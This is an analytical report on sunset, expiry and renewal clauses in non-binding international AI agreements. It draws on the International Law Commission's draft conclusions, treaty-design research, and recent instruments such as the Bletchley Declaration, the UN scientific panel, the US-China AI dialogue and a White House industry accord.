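# Sunset and Renewal Clauses in Non-Binding International Agreements on AI

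## What a non-binding agreement is, and what an end date can change in it

A sunset clause (also called an expiry clause) ends an agreement, or part of it, on a set date or when a set event occurs, unless the participants renew it. Such clauses appear in statutes and treaties. In international cooperation on AI, they matter mostly for non-binding agreements, which are texts that states agree on without intending to create rights or duties under international law. Governments have responded to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, mainly with non-binding declarations such as the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023.

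A party to a treaty usually cannot leave at will. Under article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), if a treaty has no provision on termination or withdrawal, a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and then on twelve months' notice. An end date in a treaty therefore frees the parties from duties that none of them could otherwise escape alone. A non-binding agreement imposes no such duties, and a government can ignore it or announce its departure at any time without breaking international law, so an end date in one looks redundant.

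The usual argument for giving even a non-binding agreement an expiry date is that it keeps the commitment from becoming permanent in practice. Whether this is right depends on what such an agreement can do while it lasts and how much of its effect continues after it expires.

### How a treaty differs from a non-binding agreement

Whether an international agreement is binding depends on the intention of the states that make it, whatever its title. The most recent official work on this question comes from the International Law Commission, the body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law. The Commission took up the subject in 2023 and appointed Mathias Forteau of France as Special Rapporteur, the member who writes the reports that the others debate, according to its *Non-legally binding international agreements* (2025). Forteau noted in his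 *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2025) that some 50 delegations had spoken on the topic in the General Assembly's legal committee in October 2024. Most stressed its practical importance and did not want the Commission to write rules that would make these agreements less flexible.

The Commission's drafting committee reworked six proposed draft conclusions into five, which its chair presented on 5 June 2026. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) gives the reasons for each change. Draft conclusion 3 defines a non-binding agreement as a written agreement between states, or one involving international organizations, that "as such, does not create any rights or obligations" or other binding effects under international law. The committee chose "as such" to leave room for indirect legal consequences. It added "under international law" because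 an agreement with no legal force between states may still have force under one state's domestic law.

Under draft conclusion 4, an agreement is not binding if the participants had no common intention to be legally bound. They may state their intention expressly; if they do not, an interpreter weighs a range of elements together, case by case. A document's title does little to settle the question. In *Somalia v. Kenya* (2017) the International Court of Justice held that a memorandum of understanding was a treaty, and in May 2025 it denied the force of a treaty to a document known as the "Bata Convention", on which Gabon had relied against Equatorial Guinea. Santalova (2026) reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that some members of the Commission thought the Gabon case a poor guide for this topic, because the dispute there was whether the document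 was a treaty or only a draft of one.

Under draft conclusion 5, an express statement that a text is non-binding is now "normally sufficient" to identify the participants' intention. Forteau had proposed "sufficient" without the adverb. The committee's concern was texts whose other provisions contradict the disclaimer, for instance by sending disputes to a tribunal. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal* (Oyarzábal, 2026) records a minority view on the Commission. He saw no reason to doubt an intention that participants had put in writing, and he opposed a qualifying adverb because it would undermine the priority of express intent. In practice the two positions lead to different results only for badly drafted texts. The word "normally" poses little risk to a government that signs a clear disclaimer (the worked example later includes wording) and keeps treaty machinery out of the rest of the document.

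The Commission has not yet written the list of elements for texts without a disclaimer; it left placeholders and expects to take up the list in 2027. It has also left open the status of mixed texts, which combine binding and non-binding provisions. Santalova mentions two codes of conduct against piracy, the Yaoundé Code and the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code. Both are expressly non-binding except for a single provision, on mutual assistance in one and on consultations in the other. In his third report (A/CN.4/790, February 2026), Forteau took the view that a binding provision automatically turns the whole agreement into a treaty, but after members raised these examples he undertook to address such exceptional cases in the commentary. Negotiators who want a legally binding expiry date, so that nobody can carry on past it, therefore risk turning the document into the treaty they meant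 to avoid.

Whether a commitment is vague is a separate question from whether it is binding. The Institut de Droit International (1983), a learned society of international lawyers, took the position that duties to cooperate, to consult or to take something into consideration are legal obligations, and that a third party may judge, within limits, whether a state has performed them in good faith. It treated commitments that states intend to be only politically binding as a separate category. A vague promise to consult is therefore binding when it is part of a treaty, even though a precise numerical limit in a declaration can be non-binding.

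### What legal effects a non-binding text may still have

Forteau made preliminary observations on this part of the subject in the third report, and draft conclusions should follow in 2027. The spring 2026 debate already shows where members see effects and where they disagree. Oyarzábal, who had earlier compared non-binding agreements to Coke Zero, conceded after hearing the states that "even unsweetened beverages can make you gain weight". He urged the Commission to address the indirect effects openly but in general terms.

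According to Santalova, members pointed to three uses of non-binding agreements that have legal consequences:

- **Interpreting treaties.** When states that share a treaty later agree on how they read it, an interpreter may take that agreement into account, and Fife notes that it need not be binding to count as subsequent practice. If the parties to an arms treaty declared that one of its terms covers autonomous systems, a court could use the declaration when it reads the treaty.
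- **Forming custom.** Customary international law arises from general practice that states accept as law. A declaration can be part of the evidence, though a disclaimer in the same document weakens it, since states that deny legal force are hardly voicing a sense of legal duty.
- **Preparing a treaty.** Negotiators may carry the wording of a declaration over into a binding text.

Members were more cautious about estoppel and good faith. Estoppel prevents a state from going back on a clear position after another state has relied on it to its detriment. The Commission has not settled whether estoppel applies to non-binding agreements. If it did apply, a government that had dismantled a programme because its rival promised restraint might have a legal complaint when the rival resumed.

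An expiry date would limit some of these effects more than others. It is most useful against a claim of reliance, because a state that promised restraint until the end of 2029 gives nobody good reason to count on its restraint in 2030. It matters less for treaty interpretation, because an expired declaration is still evidence of what the parties thought when they made it. It does not affect custom. If states have come to follow a practice because they think the law requires it, their duty rests on custom and continues even if the declaration that started the practice lapses, meaning that its term runs out without renewal.

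In paragraph 196 of the third report, as Oyarzábal describes it, Forteau also asked whether the rules on treaties, including those on amendment, suspension and termination, could sometimes apply by analogy to non-binding agreements. Oyarzábal was reluctant to pursue the question for fear of blurring the distinction that the project is meant to clarify. Until the Commission takes a position, drafters cannot count on general law to fill a gap. If the text does not specify how long it lasts, who may renew it or what happens if nobody does, article 56 does not settle the question, and the participants will have to do so politically.

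### Why governments choose the weaker form

Non-binding agreements are quick to make. Many constitutions require parliament to approve a treaty before the government may ratify it, but a non-binding agreement generally doesn't need that approval. Oyarzábal warns that a government could use such an agreement to get around its legislature. Participants can also revise the text without a formal amendment procedure. In written replies that Forteau summarizes, some states called flexibility and informality the core value of these agreements.

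States that choose a non-binding form make their promises less credible. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman asked in *The Design of International Agreements* (2005) why states that want others to keep their promises so often choose forms that carry little penalty for breaking them. Treaty form, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring all increase what a state can expect to lose by violating an agreement, which makes compliance more likely. Guzman's explanation is that a company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other party, but a state that breaks an international agreement mostly loses reputation, and the injured state gains nothing from that loss. Strengthening a promise therefore increases the participants' combined loss whenever one of them breaks it.

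To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose that compliance is worth 100 to the participants together, that they would comply with a declaration 70% of the time, and that breaking a declaration does no harm beyond the lost compliance. The declaration is then worth 70. A treaty raises compliance to 80%, but each violation does 60 worth of damage to reputations and relations. The treaty is therefore worth 0.8 × 100 minus 0.2 × 60, or 68, slightly less than the declaration. If the treaty raised compliance to 90%, it would be worth 84 and the participants should sign it.

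Guzman's argument fits frontier AI fairly well. A limit that looks sensible when ministers sign it may look pointless or harmful two years later, and the more likely that is, the more likely a government is to break it. Making the agreement non-binding keeps the damage small when that happens. An end date addresses the same uncertainty by letting a government stop without violating anything. The two devices are partly substitutes, so a state that has already chosen a non-binding agreement gains less from an end date than a treaty party would. It still gains something, because dropping a public promise early damages its reputation even where no law is involved.

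### Hardening and lock-in

The worry that a soft commitment will become permanent runs together two developments that need different remedies.

Hardening is the process by which a non-binding commitment gains legal force, or by which governments and courts come to treat it as binding. The wartime agreements of Yalta and Potsdam are an old example. Oscar Schachter's *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (1977) cites the view of Hersch Lauterpacht, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, that they contained "definite rules of conduct which may be regarded as legally binding". The United States disagreed about Yalta, telling Japan in 1956 that it regarded the agreement as a statement of common purposes. Lauterpacht found obligations in the text itself, so the case shows how some readers can come to see a political document as having legal force without any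 later decision to make it binding.

Members of the Commission disagree about whether conduct after signature can do the same. Two, Nilüfer Oral and Patrícia Galvão Teles, raised the problem of "evolving intent", where participants start with a political understanding and come to regard it as law. Oyarzábal doubted that later practice can turn a non-binding agreement into a treaty, but thought it might create a separate obligation with the same content. His version is harder for a drafter to deal with, because a separate obligation would not expire with the agreement.

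Lock-in means that an arrangement has become very hard or impossible to change, whatever its legal form. Lawyers can often tell from texts and judgments whether a commitment has hardened into law, but finding lock-in requires looking at budgets, staff, equipment and habits, which a later section covers.

A voluntary commitment can become legally binding and still be easy to leave. In 1989 two UN bodies introduced a voluntary procedure under which exporters of certain hazardous chemicals were to seek the importing country's consent. States turned it into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention of 1998. Under article 28, a party may withdraw by giving a year's notice once the convention has been in force for that party for three years.

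An AI agreement could lock governments in without hardening into binding law. Suppose twenty governments agree, in a non-binding declaration, that developers should report any training run above a certain threshold of computing power. Developers build their accounting around the threshold, new national AI institutes hire staff to read the reports, and insurers write the threshold into policies. Five years later, it no longer identifies the dangerous systems. Every government is legally free to drop it, but none does, because each would have to rebuild its own system and persuade the others to change theirs too.

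A disclaimer is a reasonable defence against hardening but does not address lock-in. An expiry date at least forces a decision about the text at a known time, so its supporters propose it as a remedy for both problems.

### Kinds of sunset clause, and a confusing namesake

The European Parliament's study *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law* (2022) classifies sunset clauses by whether they end all or part of an agreement, and by whether the ending is conditional or unconditional. The World Trade Organization's founding agreements, which are treaties, contain examples. Article 9 of the Agreement on Textiles and Clothing ended the whole agreement after ten years and ruled out any extension. Article 31 of the Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures provided that a few provisions, including the protection for certain research subsidies, would expire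 after five years unless members agreed to extend them. Members did not agree, so those provisions lapsed at the end of 1999, while the rest of the agreement stayed in force.

A partial clause suits an AI agreement in which some parts will go out of date sooner than others. A list of dangerous capabilities or a computing threshold could expire after two years while the undertaking to share information about accidents continues. However, the part that expires may be the only part with any substance. A conditional clause needs a condition that outsiders can check. An agreement that lasts "until the participants adopt a treaty on the same subject" meets this requirement, but one that lasts "until the risks are under control" invites disputes over whether it is still in effect.

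In investment treaties, a "sunset clause" keeps protections in force after the treaty has ended or a party has left, which is nearly the opposite of setting an end date. A better name for it is a survival clause. The best-known example is article 47 of the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 treaty that protects foreign investors in energy. When a state withdraws, investments already made on its territory stay protected for another twenty years. Italy's withdrawal took effect at the start of 2016, so investors who were there by then can invoke the treaty against it until 2036. A trade ministry's lawyer and an AI adviser could therefore agree that a text needs a sunset clause but expect it to do contrary things.

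An AI agreement may well need both an expiry clause for the agreement and a survival clause for confidentiality, because companies that hand over confidential test results will want them kept secret after the agreement ends. The drafter should call the clauses by those names. If the agreement is non-binding, the survival clause will be too, and any company that wants enforceable secrecy will have to rely on national law or a contract.

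### Who has to act

An end date in a non-binding agreement changes who must act to determine whether the commitment continues. It doesn't release anyone from a legal duty, because the agreement never created one. Without an end date, the commitment continues until a government repudiates it, and that government has to do so in public, explain itself to the others and take the blame. If there is an end date and the default outcome (what happens if nobody acts in time) is that the agreement ends, its supporters have to act instead. They must put renewal on an agenda and get whatever consent the renewal rule requires, while a government that has lost interest need only stay silent.

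An end date can end useful commitments as readily as obsolete ones, since a distracted ministry can let either lapse. Its effect also depends entirely on the default. If the agreement renews automatically unless somebody objects, opponents must still act to end it, as they would without a date, though they now have a fixed occasion to do so. And a lapse ends only the agreement. The twenty governments with their reporting threshold would still have the same staff, forms and insurance policies the next day. An expiry date can prevent that kind of permanence only if someone uses the deadline to change them.

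## How long current AI agreements are meant to last

None of the main non-binding agreements on AI has a sunset clause or a renewal rule. These agreements include the Bletchley Declaration, the declarations of later summits, the OECD and G7 texts, and the statements governments issued in autumn 2026. By omitting both provisions, the drafters let each commitment continue by default until a government repudiates it or officials stop working on it.

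Many of the texts contain dates that a reader could easily mistake for expiry dates. Some fix the next meeting. Others set a deadline for a report or for companies to publish something, or limit how long an expert may serve. If such a date passes and nobody acts, the agreement continues.

| Instrument | Date | Parties | End date | Review date | Follow-up meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019, amended 2023 and 2024 | OECD members and other adherents, 47 in 2024 | None | Report within five years of adoption, then regularly | None; a standing committee follows the text |
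| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | G7 governments, for AI developers to apply | None | "As necessary", no date | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | None | 2024 |
| Political declaration on military AI | February 2023, final text November 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | None | Promise to refine the measures, no date | Continued discussions, no date |
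| Seoul Declaration and ministerial statement | 21–22 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | None | None | Paris summit |
| Paris summit statement | 11 February 2025 | About 60 countries and organizations | None | None | Several events run by other bodies |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | UN General Assembly | None for the bodies; three-year terms for panel members | Consultations after the second Dialogue | Geneva 2026, New York 2027 |
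| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | 88 countries and organizations | None | None | Switzerland, 2027 |
| Call for control of frontier AI | 21 September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | None | None | None |
| US–China AI dialogue | 25–26 September 2026 | United States and China | None announced | None announced | November 2026 |
| UK–Norway statement of intent | 12 November 2026 | United Kingdom and Norway | None | None | "Regular contact" |
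| For comparison: White House accord | 29 September 2026 | US president and six companies | None | None | Regular company meetings, no dates |

### Reviews that cannot end anything

The OECD AI Principles, the oldest text in the table, have the firmest review clause. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly high-income countries, adopted them in May 2019 as a recommendation of its Council, which carries political weight but no legal force. The recommendation required the responsible committee to report to the Council on implementation within five years and regularly after that. The Council updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and amended the principles more widely in May 2024, just under five years after adopting them. The 2019 wording would have stayed in place if the committee had never reported.

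In May 2019 GPT-2 was the best-known language model, and in May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o. That five-year gap between reviews did little harm to broad principles such as transparency and accountability, but a list of dangerous capabilities would have become useless long before the committee reviewed it.

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct lists eleven actions for organizations that develop advanced AI. The G7 governments called the code a living document and promised to review and update it as necessary, but they set no date, so the promise is not a review clause in the strict sense. The code remains in use mainly because companies report on how they apply it, through a framework the OECD opened in February 2025. Each round of reports gives officials a reason to keep the code without anyone deciding that it should continue.

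The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a final version that November. The endorsing states promised to continue their discussions and to refine the measures or add new ones, but set no date for doing so. In February 2026, at a separate series of conferences on military AI, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. The United States and China did not. The American refusal did not withdraw the country's endorsement of the 2023 declaration, but it left other governments unsure how committed the declaration's main author still was. The declaration sets no date by which the United States would have to clarify its position.

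Delivery deadlines can also be mistaken for expiry dates. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the time of the Paris summit. That date limited how long they could take to write the frameworks, not how long they should follow them. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal by scientists and public figures, asked governments to agree binding limits by the end of 2026. No such agreement existed in early September, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Missing this kind of deadline leaves governments without a new agreement, whereas failing to renew an agreement under a sunset clause would end one they already had.

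### The summits as informal renewal

The AI summits come closest to a working renewal procedure, although no text describes them that way. At Bletchley, the participants agreed to meet again in 2024. South Korea hosted the next summit with the United Kingdom as co-host, followed by France in 2025 and India in 2026. Each time, the host chose the title and topics, and anything it left out dropped off the agenda. The host then circulated a draft and negotiated until it had a text that enough governments would sign. The new declaration usually acknowledged the earlier ones but neither extended nor repealed them.

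The focus of the summits has shifted considerably, as their titles show. The declaration from Britain's "AI Safety Summit" concentrated on serious harm from frontier models. The Seoul texts added innovation and inclusion to safety. The statement from France's "AI Action Summit" was mostly about access, work, energy use and AI in the public interest. India's "AI Impact Summit" continued in that direction, with a charter on spreading access to AI and an emphasis on skills and shared resources.

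In the Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024, 27 countries and the EU committed to work on thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless developers reduced them. The British government said the countries would develop proposals before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds. The work stopped without any government proposing to end it or any participant having to explain why.

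Other projects survived the change of hosts. The United Kingdom, which hosted Bletchley, commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. An interim version came out before Seoul, a full report before Paris and a second full report before New Delhi. The leaders at Seoul also backed cooperation between national AI safety institutes. The institutes' network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and carried on after the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names. The report and the network had staff who expected to keep working, while the thresholds depended on ministers returning to the subject, and the next host had other priorities.

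Each state in effect renews its own commitments by signing the next text. A reluctant government can neither be bound by a majority nor stop the others, so the membership changes from one summit to the next. China endorsed the Bletchley text, did not join the Seoul ministerial statement and signed in Paris. The United States and the United Kingdom signed at Bletchley and Seoul, refused the Paris statement and joined the New Delhi declaration. It is hard to establish how the British refusal in Paris affected Britain's earlier commitments. The government said that the Paris text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, but it did not disown Bletchley. As far as any text shows, the 2023 commitments still stand, alongside later declarations that give them much less emphasis.

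This looseness has advantages. The number of participants rose from 29 to 88 in a little over two years, and a host could correct its predecessor's narrow focus without reopening an old text. If renewing the Bletchley wording had required everyone's consent, the renewal might well have failed in 2025, when the new US government disliked the word "safety".

The Bletchley and Seoul commitments had no end date, and parts of them faded within a year. This fits poorly with the worry that soft commitments become permanent without one. A renewal date for the thresholds would have made the participants in Paris choose publicly between continuing the work and dropping it, a use that the usual argument overlooks. They might still have dropped it, but other governments and the companies concerned would have known.

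### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries were parties to none of the significant international initiatives on AI governance and only seven were parties to all of them, according to Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025). In response, the General Assembly created two bodies in which every member state has a say: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN launched in New York in September 2025 (World Economic Forum, *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance*, 2025).

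In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set the rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. It produces an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Their terms run until early 2029.

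The panel's members serve three-year terms, but the panel itself will continue after those terms end because the resolution sets no end date for it. It can't write reports without members, however, so the Assembly will have to act in 2029 if it wants the work to go on. Opponents can then delay or contest appointments without proposing to abolish the panel. A majority can overcome that resistance, as it did in 2026. Under a consensus rule, either of the two opponents could have kept the panel empty.

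The Dialogue has a schedule and a weak form of review. The resolution provides for meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. After the second meeting, the co-chairs are to hold consultations among governments on common priorities for AI governance. The results will feed into the Assembly's planned review of the Global Digital Compact, a broader 2024 UN declaration on digital policy, during its 2027–28 session. Governments could use that review to strengthen or change the Dialogue, or they could lose interest in it, but the resolution doesn't make the Dialogue's survival depend on the outcome.

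Bengio, now one of the panel's two co-chairs, sees no signs that AI development will slow down, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. This matters less for the panel, which can change its subject every year, than for a text with fixed wording. The Assembly built flexibility into the annual report rather than the institution. That suits scientific advice better than it would suit a limit on what developers may do.

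### The US–China dialogue

The newest AI arrangement between the United States and China has almost no public text. After President Trump received President Xi in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the president's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American announcement gave the date of the next exchange as "by" November, and the Chinese one as "in" November. This difference was harmless because a November meeting satisfies both. The same discrepancy in an expiry date could lead one side to believe that the agreement had another month to run.

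The US and China scheduled a meeting for November but left open how long the dialogue would last. Shortly before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place, and public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

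Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Reports of the meeting focus on the military understanding and do not establish that the dialogue held its promised session.

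An unwritten understanding cannot have a sunset clause, and it falls outside the International Law Commission's draft definition, which covers only written agreements. Its content is also uncertain. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first speaks of human involvement in "any military decisions" and later of "no major military operation" starting without a human. The second version might let a commander leave the choice of a minor target to an autonomous system, which the first would not allow. The November 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi on human control over the use of nuclear weapons also had no set duration, but the White House published it.

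The incident channel still needs much practical preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need technical staff. He thought the channel could remain useful when tensions were high, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, though he still saw dialogue as a useful way to build confidence.

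If McGuire is right, an expiry date on the channel would be a bad idea. Two rivals need a hotline most when relations are at their worst, which is also when they would find it hardest to agree to renew it. An expiry date would make more sense for the dialogue. Governments can let a series of meetings lapse and start again later, and a fixed term would make them judge whether the meetings had produced anything.

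### Two statements from autumn 2026

Prime Minister Støre of Norway and President Stubb of Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. They ask companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They ask governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

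The first 22 signatures came from 20 countries and the European Commission, with Finland signing twice. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, and that the call creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. Other leaders may still sign, and there is no deadline for doing so. There is also no date for a review or a follow-up meeting.

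The missing end date matters little, because the signatories mostly ask others to act and undertake very little themselves that could expire. The lack of a follow-up meeting matters more, because nobody is assigned to check whether companies or UN members responded. The signatories are named leaders, several of whom will face elections before any new institution could open, and the call has no rule on whether an endorsement still stands after the leader who gave it leaves office. A successor can treat the endorsement as a predecessor's opinion or renew it by signing again.

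Britain, which is not on that list, made a separate arrangement with Norway. Ministers from both countries signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* on 12 November 2026. They agreed to explore cooperation in areas including computing infrastructure, defence, the testing of advanced AI and international governance, and to "remain in regular contact". Two named ministries coordinate the work.

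The statement "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law", a disclaimer that would normally settle its legal status under the Commission's draft conclusion 5. The drafters wrote nothing about duration. The cooperation is subject to each side's laws, policies and available resources, so either government can let it shrink by pointing to its budget. This makes formal withdrawal unnecessary, but it also makes it difficult for the other side to know when the arrangement has ended in practice. That is probably acceptable for two friendly governments exploring possible projects. A promise to hold back a dangerous capability would need a clearer ending, because a partner that wrongly believed it was still in effect could be harmed.

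### The White House accord as a comparison

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which similarly leaves its duration open. Only one state signed it, so it is not an agreement between states, and the rules the Commission is drafting would not cover it.

The companies accepted four layers of control, described in the National Law Review. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment for risks such as cyber and biological threats. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside evaluator assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it provides for no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise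 it. The signatories also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards, but the accord does not specify how often.

The accord mentions its legal future in only one sentence, near the end: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws ..." The signatories raise binding rules as a possibility, but they set no date or condition and make no one responsible for proposing them. The sentence is not a review clause, because it doesn't require anyone to re-examine anything. In the next sentence, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies commit to the controls "regardless of whether this is required" of them.

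Together, the two sentences mean that the companies' promise continues whether or not Congress legislates. It would continue alongside any statute, even where the two differ, because the signatories did not provide for the law to replace it.

The closest thing the accord has to a review date is the beginning of February 2027, when a government report on AI is due. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The officials could use the report to recommend legislation or to judge how the companies have carried out their promises, but their task is AI policy in general, and the accord will continue whatever they write.

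Company promises can also have legal effects that a declaration between governments would not. Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty in itself, as the National Law Review points out, but a US company that misleads customers about its safety practices can face a case under consumer protection law. A public pledge to use independent auditors may become evidence in such a case. An expiry date would set a clear day after which a company no longer claimed to follow the accord, provided it also removed the claim from its website and contracts.

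## Choosing the initial term and the renewal rule

The drafter of a sunset clause has to decide how long the initial term lasts and who must agree to extend it. The two decisions affect each other, because a shorter term keeps the text current but makes participants seek renewal more often. Most of the research on duration concerns treaties, so some of its conclusions need adjusting for non-binding agreements.

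### Why states limit how long a treaty lasts

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos explains fixed terms as a form of insurance. States often expect an agreement to produce gains but do not know who will get them. Her *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models states that learn from experience with the agreement how its gains are divided. The less they know at the start, the more reason they have to limit the agreement's duration and renegotiate once they know more.

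Suppose, with invented figures, that two governments agree to share the results of safety tests on their companies' AI systems. One will gain 6 a year and the other will lose 2, but neither knows beforehand which it will be. Over ten years, each has an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 20. The average gain is 20, but a cautious government may refuse to avoid the possible loss. Now suppose the agreement ends after two years and the governments renegotiate it to share the gains equally. Renegotiating takes 1 from each government, and each then gains 2 a year for the remaining eight years. The early winner finishes with 27 and the early loser with 11. The average gain falls from 20 to 19, but both governments now gain whatever happens, so both can sign.

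The example contains the three factors that *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) tested on a random sample of treaties. States used finite terms more when uncertainty was greater and when they were more risk-averse, and less when such terms were more burdensome.

Her 2001 model also includes a factor that favours longer terms. She calls it noise, meaning that results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement. If serious AI incidents occur about once a year on average, two governments that share incident reports have roughly a 14% chance of seeing none in a two-year term. They would then have to decide on renewal without knowing whether the reporting channel worked. The rarity of serious incidents is therefore a reason for a longer term, even though the technology changes quickly enough to favour a short one.

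The insurance an end date provides matters less in a non-binding agreement, because a party that loses out early can stop cooperating anyway. The end date spares it only the damage to its reputation from doing so.

A fixed term can also make a promise more believable. *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law* (Koremenos, 2016) argues that uncertainty is a major reason why states break agreements, so they are less likely to break one that allows for it. This contrasts with the usual view in international relations that states gain credibility by binding themselves for as long as possible. The argument also applies well to non-binding commitments. Other governments have more reason to believe a promise to withhold a certain capability for two years than a promise to withhold it forever, because no government can know what it will want in 2040.

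A withdrawal clause also insures against bad outcomes, but usually only for the state that uses it, while a fixed term covers all the parties. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* classes withdrawal as a unilateral device and limited duration as a collective one. Helfer also describes a drawback of easy exit: states that expect their partners to leave have less reason to invest in compliance. He cites an older view that an agreement with a short duration or easy withdrawal has less need for other safeguards. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her 2016 book, Koremenos rejects the idea that such devices are interchangeable, because each solves a different problem. Her position suits non-binding agreements better, because participants are already free to leave, and an end date also requires them all to decide together whether to continue.

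### How common finite terms are

The chapter draws on 234 agreements that Koremenos selected at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's published collection of registered treaties. They cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. The typical agreement has a finite term. More than 80% of the economic agreements end on a set date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. *Networked Nonproliferation* cites her finding that about half of security treaties have a limited duration, five years on average.

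In *The Continent of International Law* (2009), a working paper on an earlier version of the sample, Koremenos had one group of coders judge which problems the states were trying to solve and a separate group record the design of the text, so that knowledge of one would not influence the other. The most common problem, found in 66% of 145 agreements, was uncertainty about future conditions and their effect on costs and benefits. It was present in 80% of the economic agreements and 48% of the environmental ones, which fits the more frequent use of finite terms in economic treaties. This pattern suggests that an agreement on frontier AI, where future conditions are also uncertain, would be a strong candidate for an end date.

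However, the sample offers little direct evidence about declarations like Bletchley because, as Koremenos points out, it omits informal agreements. She also excluded texts that do not call for any behaviour an outsider could observe, a rule that would remove much of what governments have signed on AI even if they had registered it as a treaty. And because she counted each agreement once, however often the parties extended it, the figures show what drafters planned at the outset, but not how many finite agreements went on for decades through repeated extension.

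Treaty negotiators also have a reason to set finite terms that drafters of a declaration lack. Under article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state usually cannot freely leave a treaty that has no provision for ending it. The high share of treaties with finite terms is therefore weak evidence that declarations need end dates too, though it does show that governments consider a fixed term a normal request.

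### Partners with a history and partners on the rise

In *Design in Context* (2014), Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam argued that research of this kind had overlooked states' existing agreements with each other. They found that both this history and the problem states want to solve help explain how they design a new agreement.

A plausible reason is that earlier cooperation has already taught the partners some of what they would otherwise learn during a trial period. Britain and Norway have worked together for decades, so neither needs a short first term to find out whether the other is responsive. The United States and China have little experience cooperating on AI, so they have more reason to begin a regular dialogue with a short term and lengthen it later. But familiarity with a partner does not reduce uncertainty about the technology, so close allies who agree on a capability threshold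 still need to revisit it as soon as rivals would.

A state's preferred term also depends on how it expects its power to change. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to become stronger gives something up by accepting terms that make an agreement costly to leave, because it could bargain for better terms later. By the same reasoning, a government that expects its companies to pull ahead in AI should prefer a short term, while one that expects to fall behind should want to keep today's terms for longer. Negotiators may therefore present a disagreement about who will be ahead at the next renewal as one about technical review cycles.

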